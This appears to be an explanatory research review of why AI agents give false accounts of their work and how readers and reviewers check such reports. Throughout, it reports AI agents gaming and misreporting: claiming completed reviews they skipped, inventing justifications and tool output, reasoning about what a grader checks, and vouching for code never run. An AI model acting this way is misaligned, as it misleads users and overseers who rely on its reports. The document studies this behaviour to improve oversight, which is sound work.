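In two recorded attempts, the model first tried to send the clips to a download tray without permission, and the tool rejected the request. The model apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle" to the tray. Both times it later got permission and delivered the clips to a review shelf, and both attempts earned full reward.

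The grading program checked that the model had picked the right clips, that a receipt existed for an approved delivery, and that nothing else had changed. It never read the conversation, even though accurate reporting was part of the task.

This case is milder than the worked example because the honest attempt also earned full reward, so the grader did not favour the false claim, although it did not penalise it either. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing from them when they all earn the same reward, as the recorded attempts at this task did. The false claim would become more common only if it happened to occur in attempts that scored better for some other reason.

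Huang and colleagues' system adds a second agent that reviews the grading programs before training. In a different task, the model had to archive certain files before deleting them, and the reviewer noticed that an attempt could pass even if the model archived something it shouldn't have. The builder then changed the program to check the whole file system and the sequence of actions. Extending a grader that checks only the end state so that it also checks actions is therefore fairly easy. To check what the model tells the user, someone would also have to turn the message into claims that a program can compare with those actions.

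### Competing explanations

The reward argument shows how training could produce false reports, but not that it did. Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. In specification gaming, a model satisfies the measure used in place of a goal without achieving the goal, in this case by making its work look finished. In goal misgeneralisation, the grader may never have rewarded a false claim, perhaps because the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to claim completion would then have behaved the same in training as one that had learned to complete the work, and the two would differ only on longer or more tedious jobs.

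In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes a broader tendency he calls apparent-success-seeking. On many kinds of task, the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects this comes from a jumble of learned habits and motivated reasoning, not a deliberate plan.

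A more innocent possibility is that agents lose details when they summarise long work.

| Explanation | Source of the false reports | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Graders rewarded false claims | False claims already occur in training, and become rarer when graders check them |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Claiming and doing never came apart in training | Reports in training are accurate, and false claims begin when the work gets harder |
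| Apparent-success-seeking | Training left a general habit of looking successful | Many kinds of flattering error, mostly on work that is hard to check |
| Loss of detail | The agent summarises imperfectly | Errors in both directions, mostly after long runs |

Loss of detail is a poor explanation for the false claims in OverclaimBench. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and four of the benchmark's five folders would fill at most 27% of the smallest window among the proprietary models. The largest folder would also fit, filling 76%. Agents also often claimed a full review after reading less than a tenth of the material, and a gap that large is hard to lose track of. Loss of detail probably does explain some smaller errors, such as a wrong count.

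In other cases, the model clearly had the right information. The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a multiple-choice question on which the model calculated 3,300, which was not among the options. It guessed which option the answer key contained, then wrote out a calculation that appeared to lead to that option. In its reasoning, it decided to leave out a total that would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic found answers at least this misleading about their own calculation in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

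The same card has evidence against the purest form of goal misgeneralisation, which requires accurate reports during training. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to review summaries of about 1.5 million attempts from the last phase of Opus 5's training. In some attempts, Opus 5 told the user about reasoning or checks that did not appear in its reasoning text. It also sometimes invented program output or file contents for work it had not done.

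In one attempt during training, the model had to solve a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. It wrote privately that the answer to such puzzles is commonly B and that it would go with B, then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges. If B was correct, a grader that checked only the letter would have rewarded the invented justification along with the guess. Anthropic doesn't say how its grader scored the attempt, so the example shows that such reports occurred during training but not that reward caused them.

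Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because they were testing the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. It said that it hadn't made the conversion only when he asked directly. Another time, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, received errors showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done.

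These errors all make the agent's work look better than it was, as his explanation predicts, and the direct answers suggest that the agent still had access to the information. He also found that agents tended to skip the harder parts of a task when it was not immediately apparent whether those parts had been done. But this is one person's experience, on tasks that he describes as more difficult and less typical than most people's. His explanation is also largely compatible with specification gaming, since he thinks the main cause is bad grading of work that is hard to check, and his explanation describes the habit that such grading might create.

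It is less clear whether models pursue a good impression without thinking about it, as he suspects, or aim more directly at the grader. An early version of Opus 4.8 listed in its reasoning what "the grader probably checks" while using a tool for scheduling social media posts. Anthropic found this in training tasks that did not explicitly tell the model it was being graded.

For Opus 5, Anthropic also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. During an expense audit, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would include two overlapping charges and note the overlap. One description of its internal activity at that point included "the grader likely won't care". The model's final report gave the double-counted total without the note. The descriptions may be wrong, and Anthropic applied the method mostly to an early version of the model and to transcripts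 that its monitoring had already flagged. Still, a habit of sounding successful doesn't easily explain this case on its own.

Each of the four explanations could be right about some reports. A useful test of the reward argument would be to train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one with a grader that reads only the report and the other with a grader that also checks the report against the log. If the copy graded only on its reports overclaimed much more, this would be strong evidence for the reward argument. Smyth and colleagues say that testing whether reward causes overclaiming was beyond the scope of their work.

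### Training on tasks that cannot succeed

OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful, a problem close to specification gaming. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) likewise acknowledges that reasoning models pursuing a high reward "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task".

To correct this, the developer trained later models on tasks they could not complete and rewarded them for admitting failure. False claims are usually hard to detect, but here the developer knows in advance that no attempt can succeed, so any report of success must be false. In the worked example, d rises to nearly 1, and honest reports earn more reward than false ones.

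To test the result, OpenAI removed all the images from a set of questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In a large set of conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

The improvement was nearly tenfold on the missing images but only a little over twofold in ordinary use. One plausible reason is that questions with missing images closely resemble the impossible tasks used in training, while a model can mislead in many other ways in ordinary conversations. The 4.8% and 2.1% are also shares of all responses, including many where the model presumably had nothing to hide.

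Tests by Guo and colleagues also suggest that a model can learn to report some kinds of obstacle without learning to report obstacles in general. GPT-5 reliably admitted that a document did not exist but usually hid its lack of a download tool, although both tasks were impossible as stated.

### Confessions

Another approach leaves the ordinary report alone and trains the model to write a second, more honest one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

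A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated in its answer can therefore admit it and still keep the reward for that answer. In the worked example, by contrast, a model that honestly reported partial work gave up the chance to claim completion, which could earn a reward of 1.

In one example, a user wanted a letter from a famous chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model realised that it couldn't easily guarantee the counts. It wrote the letter anyway and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In its confession, it marked this instruction as not followed and pointed out that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

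OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it concealed depends on how often it broke instructions. If it had done so in 22% of cases, for example, it would have concealed one violation in five. The rate of false confessions also matters, because a model that confessed every time would conceal nothing, but its confessions would be useless as warnings. OpenAI says that the confessions were very likely to be accurate and that most errors came from honest confusion.

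In a second experiment, OpenAI tested the effect of a poor grader by using a weaker model to grade both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answers' scores rose with the weak grader but fell with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak model graded them. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied.

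OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a coherent story that will get past a grader. This seems reasonable when the model has the evidence in its prompt, such as an agent's tool calls. It would be less convincing if a model became very good at inventing stories. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because it used relatively little data and computing power, and plans to test whether the honesty persists when training at a larger scale.

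For work reports, the main weakness is that the model had misunderstood or not noticed almost all the violations it failed to confess. An agent could confess to skipping 46 files if it knew it had, but not if it believed its subagents had read everything. The method also doesn't stop the misbehaviour or make the original report less misleading, so a user benefits only if someone asks for the confession and passes it on.

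Greenblatt's experience offers some informal support for asking separately. When he asked agents whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. Building the question into the process worked less well. He set up a rule that let an agent exit only after it wrote a sentence such as "I have thoroughly completed the task", and agents sometimes wrote it when it was false. This may be because an agent that admitted the gap under his rule had to go back to work, while admitting it to a user who asked afterwards had no consequence for the agent.

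### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's system cards include several tests of whether a model reports problems with its work. In one, a model summarises a flawed coding session. The user sometimes asks for the summary neutrally and sometimes adds that the model seems to have done a great job. The user never asks about problems, so the model has to raise them itself.

| Test | Earlier models | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) |
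|---|---|---|---|
| Left important failures out of the summary | 27.6% (Mythos Preview) | 3.7% | No result |
| Reported false figures from faulty data or code | Opus 4.5 was especially prone to it | 0% | 0% |
| Reached a wrong conclusion after a shallow investigation | 25% (Opus 4.7) | 0% | 0%, on a different test |

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, so greater ability alone doesn't explain the fall from 27.6% to 3.7%. (Anthropic calls the drop fivefold, but by these figures it is more than sevenfold.) When earlier models failed the faulty-data test, they had usually noticed that the code handled the data unreasonably, for example by counting broken measurements as zero, but reported the resulting numbers anyway.

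Anthropic also scored Opus 5 for misleading behaviour in about 3,200 simulated investigations. The model was much better than recent Claude models at disclosing its own bad or lazy work and at mentioning important facts, and at least as good at avoiding false claims of completion. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported even fewer such claims.

Other evidence in the Opus 5 card is less favourable. People who tried the model before release complained that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and later retracted them theatrically. Outside testers also found that it sometimes did less than they had asked. According to Mythos 5's review, the draft card understated how often the model made confident claims and then withdrew them. In the simulated investigations, there was a similar problem on a smaller scale: Opus 5 sometimes confessed to its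 faults in an over-dramatic or distracting way. This could be a side effect of rewarding disclosure, since a model can learn to make a show of honesty as well as success.

A new model is not necessarily more honest than the last. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude models transcripts in which they had already begun to sabotage safety research, let them continue, and measured how often their output did not match their reasoning. The rate was 5.4% for Opus 4.8, 15.6% for Mythos 5 and 1.6% for Opus 5. These tests involved sabotage, which is very different from writing an ordinary work report.

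Several of the tests can no longer show improvement because the newest models get perfect or nearly perfect scores. Anthropic calls the tests in the Opus 4.8 card relatively simple "toy" evaluations and says their short length makes them less predictive of long tasks, where misreporting is most likely. In the summary test, the model describes a session it did not produce, so it has no mistakes of its own to play down.

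### Why the companies' gains and OverclaimBench can both be right

The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after OpenAI had introduced its training on impossible tasks. They left 219 of 300 reviews incomplete and misled the user in 205 of those (93.6%). They explicitly claimed a full review in 106 of the 219 (48.4%), said nothing about the gap in another 99, and admitted it in only 14. The three Claude models did somewhat better but still misled the user in 138 of 189 incomplete reviews (73.0%).

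These figures don't show that the training failed. OverclaimBench includes no OpenAI model from before the change, so it can't show whether o3 would have done even worse. Also, OpenAI's 2.1% is a share of all kinds of responses, most of which involve no long review, while the 93.6% is a share of only the reviews that the agent had left unfinished.

A more important difference between the tasks is what an honest agent has to admit. On an impossible task, it reports that it couldn't do the work, whereas in OverclaimBench it would have to report that it could have done the work and didn't. Even a good grader might give that second report a low score, since the agent should have read the files. Training on impossible tasks avoids this conflict because the agent couldn't have done better, so the grader can reward the admission. It may therefore teach a model to admit obstacles without teaching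 it to admit that it stopped early. Anthropic's summary test has a similar limitation, since its failures are visible in the record that the model summarises.

Safety training can also fail to carry over from conversations to agentic work. Smyth and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which a model that learned to exploit flaws in its coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones, so a company that tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

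Greenblatt gives a less charitable reason to discount the system cards. He argues that companies improve their scores on the measures they have, whether or not the model becomes more honest elsewhere. A fixed test also gets easier as models improve, while users give stronger models harder work, and he sees the most misreporting near the limit of what a model can do. He adds that commercial incentives may make the cards too favourable. But Anthropic published its own testers' complaints and the criticism from Mythos 5, which would be surprising if the cards were mainly advertising. If the cards are too favourable, relying too much on convenient tests seems a better explanation than concealment.

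In April 2026, he estimated about a 70% chance that the specific problems he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. This fits the reward argument, because a grader would still miss many false claims on such work.

False claims about file reviews should be easier to correct, since a program can work out from the log which files an agent opened. A developer could use this in training to penalise false claims of a full review, which would raise d to nearly 1 without a better grader. The result would depend on what the program counted as opening a file. OverclaimBench counts a file as opened if the agent read a single line, so a model trained against this rule might learn to read one line of every file and truthfully report that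 it had opened them all.

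## Why do readers accept such reports?

Readers judge a report partly by how it is written. They take clear order, specific details, a confident tone and length as signs that the writer took care, and in human work they are often right. A language model can produce all of these whether or not it did the work. Readers who try to check further are usually short of time, and the agent also wrote much of what they look at.

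### Signs of care that cost almost nothing

Detail is decent evidence of work when a person writes the report. To write convincingly about 100 files without reading them, they would have to invent names and numbers, keep them consistent and hope that nobody asked a question, which might well be harder than reading the files.

Suppose that people who did a job write a detailed report 90% of the time, and that people who skipped it do so 30% of the time. A reader who was 50% confident that the job was done should be 75% confident after seeing a detailed report. But if an agent writes a detailed report 90% of the time whether or not it did the job, the reader should stay at 50%, because the detail is no longer evidence of the work, even though the report looks the same.

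Detail still gives the reader something to check. "I reviewed 221 modules" is easier to disprove than "I reviewed the code thoroughly". An admission of unfinished work is also still informative, because it makes the report look worse.

In older automated systems, engineers designed the displays that operators used to judge how far to trust the machine. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that an agent itself writes the reports people use for this judgment, and that these reports mention only about one in eleven of its actions.

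### Longer explanations, more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the wording of an explanation affects trust. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answered multiple-choice or trivia questions. Each model chose an answer first, then wrote an explanation for it. The 301 participants saw the question and the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Most had no expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so they had to rely mostly on the text.

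In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the models were right. In the second, 179 people read explanations of three different lengths, written to sound unsure, fairly sure or very sure. Longer explanations made people more confident, but the answers were no more accurate, since the model had already chosen its answer when it wrote the explanation.

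The same experiment suggests a remedy. The probability that a model assigned to its own answer was a better guide to correctness than people's estimates. When the researchers matched the model's wording to this probability, so that answers with a low probability sounded unsure, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This remedy is limited by how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews the evidence on factual questions. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is guessing. Results cluster between 70% and 85%. In one example from the paper, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would require withholding more than half of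 its correct answers.

Work reports are different because an agent often doesn't need to estimate anything. Its prompt normally records whether it opened a file. A more modest tone would help with claims such as "this should fix the bug", but adding "probably" to a false claim like "I read all the files" wouldn't correct it.

### Training on human approval

People's tendency to believe convincing text becomes a bigger problem when developers train a model on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model better or only more persuasive.

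The researchers trained small models, well below the size of today's frontier models, on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program that solved a problem. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

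| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers barely became more correct. With the first training signal, the evaluators chose wrongly between two options 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

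The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming task is more like the work agents do. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. The programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

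The result might be better in careful work, without the time limits. Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens properly, and the benchmark's correct answers came from people who had no time limit. But a developer running several agents may not spend much longer on each report. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, because the experiment can't show how strongly current training has this effect.

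### What people do when they oversee agents

Studies of people working with agents are small, but their results consistently show that few people read everything. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated during planning, but two looked away from the screen once the agent began writing and running code. The paper's title quotes a third. At the end, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarise what the first one did.

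One engineer accepted the code because it was "well-documented and readable enough", which is a judgement about how it was written. However, the engineers also had the Excel file, and when one of them saw inconsistencies in the output, he had the agent correct them. Opening the file was an easy way to check this task, and not knowing the number of functions did them no harm. But they had not checked how the script would behave with other files.

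Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from one large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, and they relied on shortcuts when reviewing.

A common shortcut was to read the agent's plan and assume the agent had followed it. One developer said of the steps in between, "I don't care what it does". This is risky because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports tend to resemble the plan most when the agent has strayed furthest from it.

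Many also took passing tests as proof that the code worked. This is sensible if the agent ran the tests and, as several developers said, the tests are good. But even a real test run can fail to prove that the code works, as with the pull request that never changed despite 225 passing tests.

Others skimmed the agent's summaries and explanations. One developer described looking over the changes and seeing that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". Such a check can expose a contradiction between the explanation and the code, but it won't reveal missing work that the explanation doesn't mention. Developers who didn't know a library or programming language tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

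These experienced developers took shortcuts even though they knew that agents make mistakes. Reviewing code that someone else wrote is slow, and each correction may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review it again. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the result as efficient rather than perfect oversight, which seems fair. One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. These accounts come from interviews, though, and the actual reviews may be less thorough than the developers said.

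### Looking for errors and missing them

Readers might do better if they looked for errors and had good tools. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and shows its steps with screenshots and its own commentary.

In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong result. In six cases, the agent had estimated the price of a youth ticket because it couldn't find the actual price, and only three people noticed. Another participant asked for a pizza and believed a record that the shopping cart held three items, when it held two. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website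 and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study compared ways to summarise a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, people correctly rejected it 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing how well the agent carried them out. Each design came with different questions, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the results show that people do not accept everything that is well presented.

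The third study compared the standard display with one that combined the checklist and links to the relevant steps. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Average time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, all judgements (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
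| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from people wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers. The new display helped people find errors faster, but not more of them, and it made people surer of the wrong answers they accepted. With 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

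Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks in the display contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a tick appeared beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. A better layout can make an agent's false statement look official but can't correct it.

Participants also had trouble telling what was missing. One said he could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. A reader of a file review has the same problem, since every finding may be accurate even if the agent read only half the files.

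### The KPMG report

Institutions can miss such problems too. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies use AI to serve customers. It had case studies from many countries and 45 citations. In June 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, tried to trace the report's citations. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 attached paraphrased or invented details to a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

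Most of the bad citations led, loosely, to a real page, so a generous reader might blame sloppy formatting. The unsupported claims are harder to excuse. GPTZero could match 33 citations to a source, and judged that 12 of the sources supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. A claim that a Japanese railway used AI agents cited a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. In another source, about a Dutch telecoms company, the "agents" were human.

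GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but others confirmed many of them. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* says that the Financial Times verified the findings and that the bank UBS called KPMG's description of its AI "factually incorrect". *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Swiss Federal Railways, Britain's National Health Service and Transport for London also disputed KPMG's descriptions of them.

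KPMG withdrew the report. Its spokesperson told City AM (*KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*) that the firm was reviewing how the report came to be published and expected staff to follow its guidelines on AI, "including human oversight to validate content". GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations or the claims, but this is a guess, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. Whatever review the firm carried out did not prevent the report from being published.

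The case concerns false statements about the world rather than an agent's account of its own work, but it is relevant because a citation works much like "I ran the tests". Readers take it as a sign that someone has checked, so they are less likely to check themselves. Checking the railway's press release would have taken a few minutes. Yet the report stood for more than seven months, while trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated its claims and chatbots cited it. Anyone reading the report could reasonably have assumed that a firm like KPMG had already checked.

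### When it is reasonable to trust a summary

People delegate work to save time, and reading every tool call would use up much of the time saved. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that oversight can be so burdensome that it undermines the reason for having an agent. The problem is older than AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that people choose an agent for its specialised knowledge and so can never hope to check its performance completely.

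A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let p be the probability that a report contains a false claim, L the loss if nobody catches it in time, s the share of false claims that the check would catch, and k the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × s × L > k

Figures from Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much time a check could save in ordinary coding. About 37% of the reports in their random sample contained an unfaithful claim, and dealing with a disputed claim took 12.7 minutes on average. A check that caught every false claim and avoided all of that work would save 0.37 × 12.7, or about 4.7 minutes per report. Trying out the new feature would often take less time than that, whereas reading a log of 59 actions and their output would often take more. The estimate is crude because the two figures come from different samples. It also leaves out the user's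 own thinking time and any damage from claims that nobody disputed.

The loss from a false claim matters as much as its probability. If one report in a hundred contains a false claim that wastes a working day, it is worth spending nearly five minutes per report on a perfect check. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations, where a failure does little harm. This is as reasonable as his colleague's decision to read every line of code that other teams depend on.

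Trusting a report is risky when an error would do serious harm and would not show up in use. The first person to open a broken web page will see that it is broken, but if an agent skips a file in a security audit, the user may not learn of a flaw in it until an attacker exploits it. Reviews and audits are especially hard to check because the report is the product, so the user has nothing else to test.

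Irreversible actions need a check before the agent acts, because even an honest final report comes too late. For this reason, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they work, and that reviewing outputs alone will not reliably catch their errors. The developers' habit of rarely watching an agent work is therefore fine when it is writing a draft they can discard, but much less so when it can delete a customer database.

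Readers can also check too little when someone else bears the loss. If KPMG did skip the checks, it saved itself the work, while UBS and the others had to correct the record. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) objects that companies treat users as the safety mechanism for agents without giving them the authority or resources to supervise, and may leave them with the blame for failures that others caused. If a firm gives an employee ten agents and no time to review their work, the work goes unchecked because of the firm's decision rather than the employee's.

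Even a careful user may underestimate p, because people judge an agent's reliability by the errors they notice. Misreported actions are hard to notice, so a long run of apparently good reports may mean only that the user never checked them. Thoroughly checking a few reports chosen at random would take little time and give a much better estimate.

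## How is a report checked against the record of actions?

To check a report thoroughly, a reviewer splits it into separate claims, looks in the log for the evidence each claim needs, and judges each claim separately. The steps are the same whether the reviewer is a person or another AI model.

### Keeping the log

An agent that can edit the log can make it agree with the report. The harness should therefore save each tool call and its output somewhere the agent's tools can't reach.

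The log also has to include the work of subagents. Some harnesses record subagents' actions in separate files, and a reviewer with only the main agent's log would wrongly conclude that no agent had opened the files the subagents read. Smyth and colleagues therefore merged these records before measuring anything. In one run, Claude Fable 5 reported that it had covered all 221 files of the payments service with six parallel reviews, and the merged log confirmed this.

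### Sorting the claims

One sentence can contain several claims. "I ran the tests and they all pass" combines a claim about an action with a claim about its outcome, and either could be false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about actions, non-actions and outcomes. Claims about scope and claims about causes are useful additional categories because they need different evidence.

| Type | Example | Evidence it needs |
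|---|---|---|
| Action | "I edited the login function" | A log entry for that edit |
| Non-action | "I did not change the configuration" | A complete log with no such change |
| Scope | "I reviewed all 40 files" | Text from every one of the files in the tool outputs |
| Outcome | "The bug is fixed" | An action that tested this after the last relevant change |
| Cause | "An outdated cache caused the crash" | A test that separates this cause from other possible ones |

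Actions are usually the easiest to check. When an agent reported that it had posted a review comment on pull request 22, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the single command that posted it. Their program looks for the first log entry that mentions the file or command named in the claim. Simple rules like this one settled 45.2% of the verdicts in their study. The reviewer still has to look at what the action did, because an agent that only read a file would also leave an entry with the file's name.

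To confirm that an agent did not do something, a reviewer needs to know that the log is complete. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) uses a constructed record as an example, in which a user allows only suppliers with verified eligibility and an agent approves one whose eligibility it only assumed. Before the checking program treats the absence of a later event as evidence, the record has to identify its final event and include a statement that the capture was complete enough for such a search. Otherwise, an event might be missing only because the recording stopped early.

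An edit meant to fix a bug looks the same in the log whether or not it worked, so an outcome claim needs a verifying action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review software should flag every outcome claim for which the log contains no such action. This seems a good use of a reader's limited time, since the flagged claims are the ones that most need a test.

A log can sometimes disprove a stated cause but can rarely establish one. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, a tool's completion message was missing, and the agent explained that the tool does not print it in dry-run mode, which only previews changes. The user then showed the agent output from a dry run that included the message. This disproved the explanation but did not show why the message was missing.

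### Four verdicts

A claim is *supported* if the log contains evidence for all of it, and *contradicted* if the log contains evidence against it. It is *unsupported* if the log shows that the agent never obtained the evidence the claim needs, even if the claim is true. It is *undecidable* if the part of the record that would settle it is missing. An unsupported claim is a fault in the report, but a reviewer shouldn't hold an undecidable claim against the agent, because the problem may only be a gap in the log.

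Studies differ in which claims they count against a report. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if it is contradicted or unsupported, and leave undecidable claims unresolved. *AgentSWE*, the test in which agents build or improve other agents, counts only reports that the evidence contradicts. It found 9 such reports among 61 final reports (15%), while Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of theirs. *AgentSWE*'s narrower rule probably explains part of the difference, but the agents and tasks also differed.

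Some of the reports in *AgentSWE* plainly contradict the record. One builder called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations resolving, one round after receiving feedback that no citations matched. Another reported that two practice tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. But if an agent truthfully reports that its program passed the practice cases, *AgentSWE* does not count a later failure on hidden cases against the report, because the agent made no claim about the hidden cases.

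How much evidence a reviewer should demand is partly a matter of judgement. One agent reported that installing a project's packages had generated a lock file, which lists their exact versions. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the command normally creates one. That seems right, since an agent that had to confirm every routine effect would fill its log and report with trivial checks. But the inference is safe only when the command's effect is predictable. A successful push, for example, doesn't normally show that a particular pull request has changed.

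### The right object, version and conditions

Real evidence can concern something other than what the claim describes. In another of Yang and colleagues' sessions, a user wanted a card in an app to display the reason for an error. The agent edited a list on the settings page instead, then reported that the reason would appear on the card. A reviewer who looked only for an edit about error reasons would have found this one and could have missed that it was in the wrong place.

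Confusing one version of the code with another causes similar mistakes. An agent pushed a fix and told the user that it was "already on that PR". The branch contained the fix, but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merged code did not include it.

It also matters which conditions a test covers. One agent had to make sure that a program gave database tables the same indexes whether it created, rebuilt or recovered the tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But the code skipped the indexes for any table that already had a multi-column key, and the passing tests had not shown whether those tables were handled correctly.

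*AgentSWE* describes a version error that is especially easy to miss. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to build an agent that repairs bugs in code repositories, reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases. It had run earlier versions of the program, but not the version it delivered. In four of the six contradicted reports from this part of the test, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

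"Unsupported" seems a more accurate verdict on this claim than *AgentSWE*'s "contradicted", because the last change to the file may have been harmless. Either way, the user had no evidence that the delivered file worked. A harness could detect this problem with little computation by storing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, each time the agent runs a file. If the delivered file's hash matches none of the stored ones, the agent did not run that version, so applying earlier test results to it requires further argument.

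An agent can also do the reverse and describe a version that the user never receives. GPT-5.5 was improving an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its third version scored 40 on the practice cases and later versions scored 20 and 30, so the third was delivered. The final report described improvements to the file that runs the agent, including safer ways of writing output, but GPT-5.5 had made those improvements in the fourth version. In the delivered version, that file was unchanged from the one GPT-5.5 had started with.

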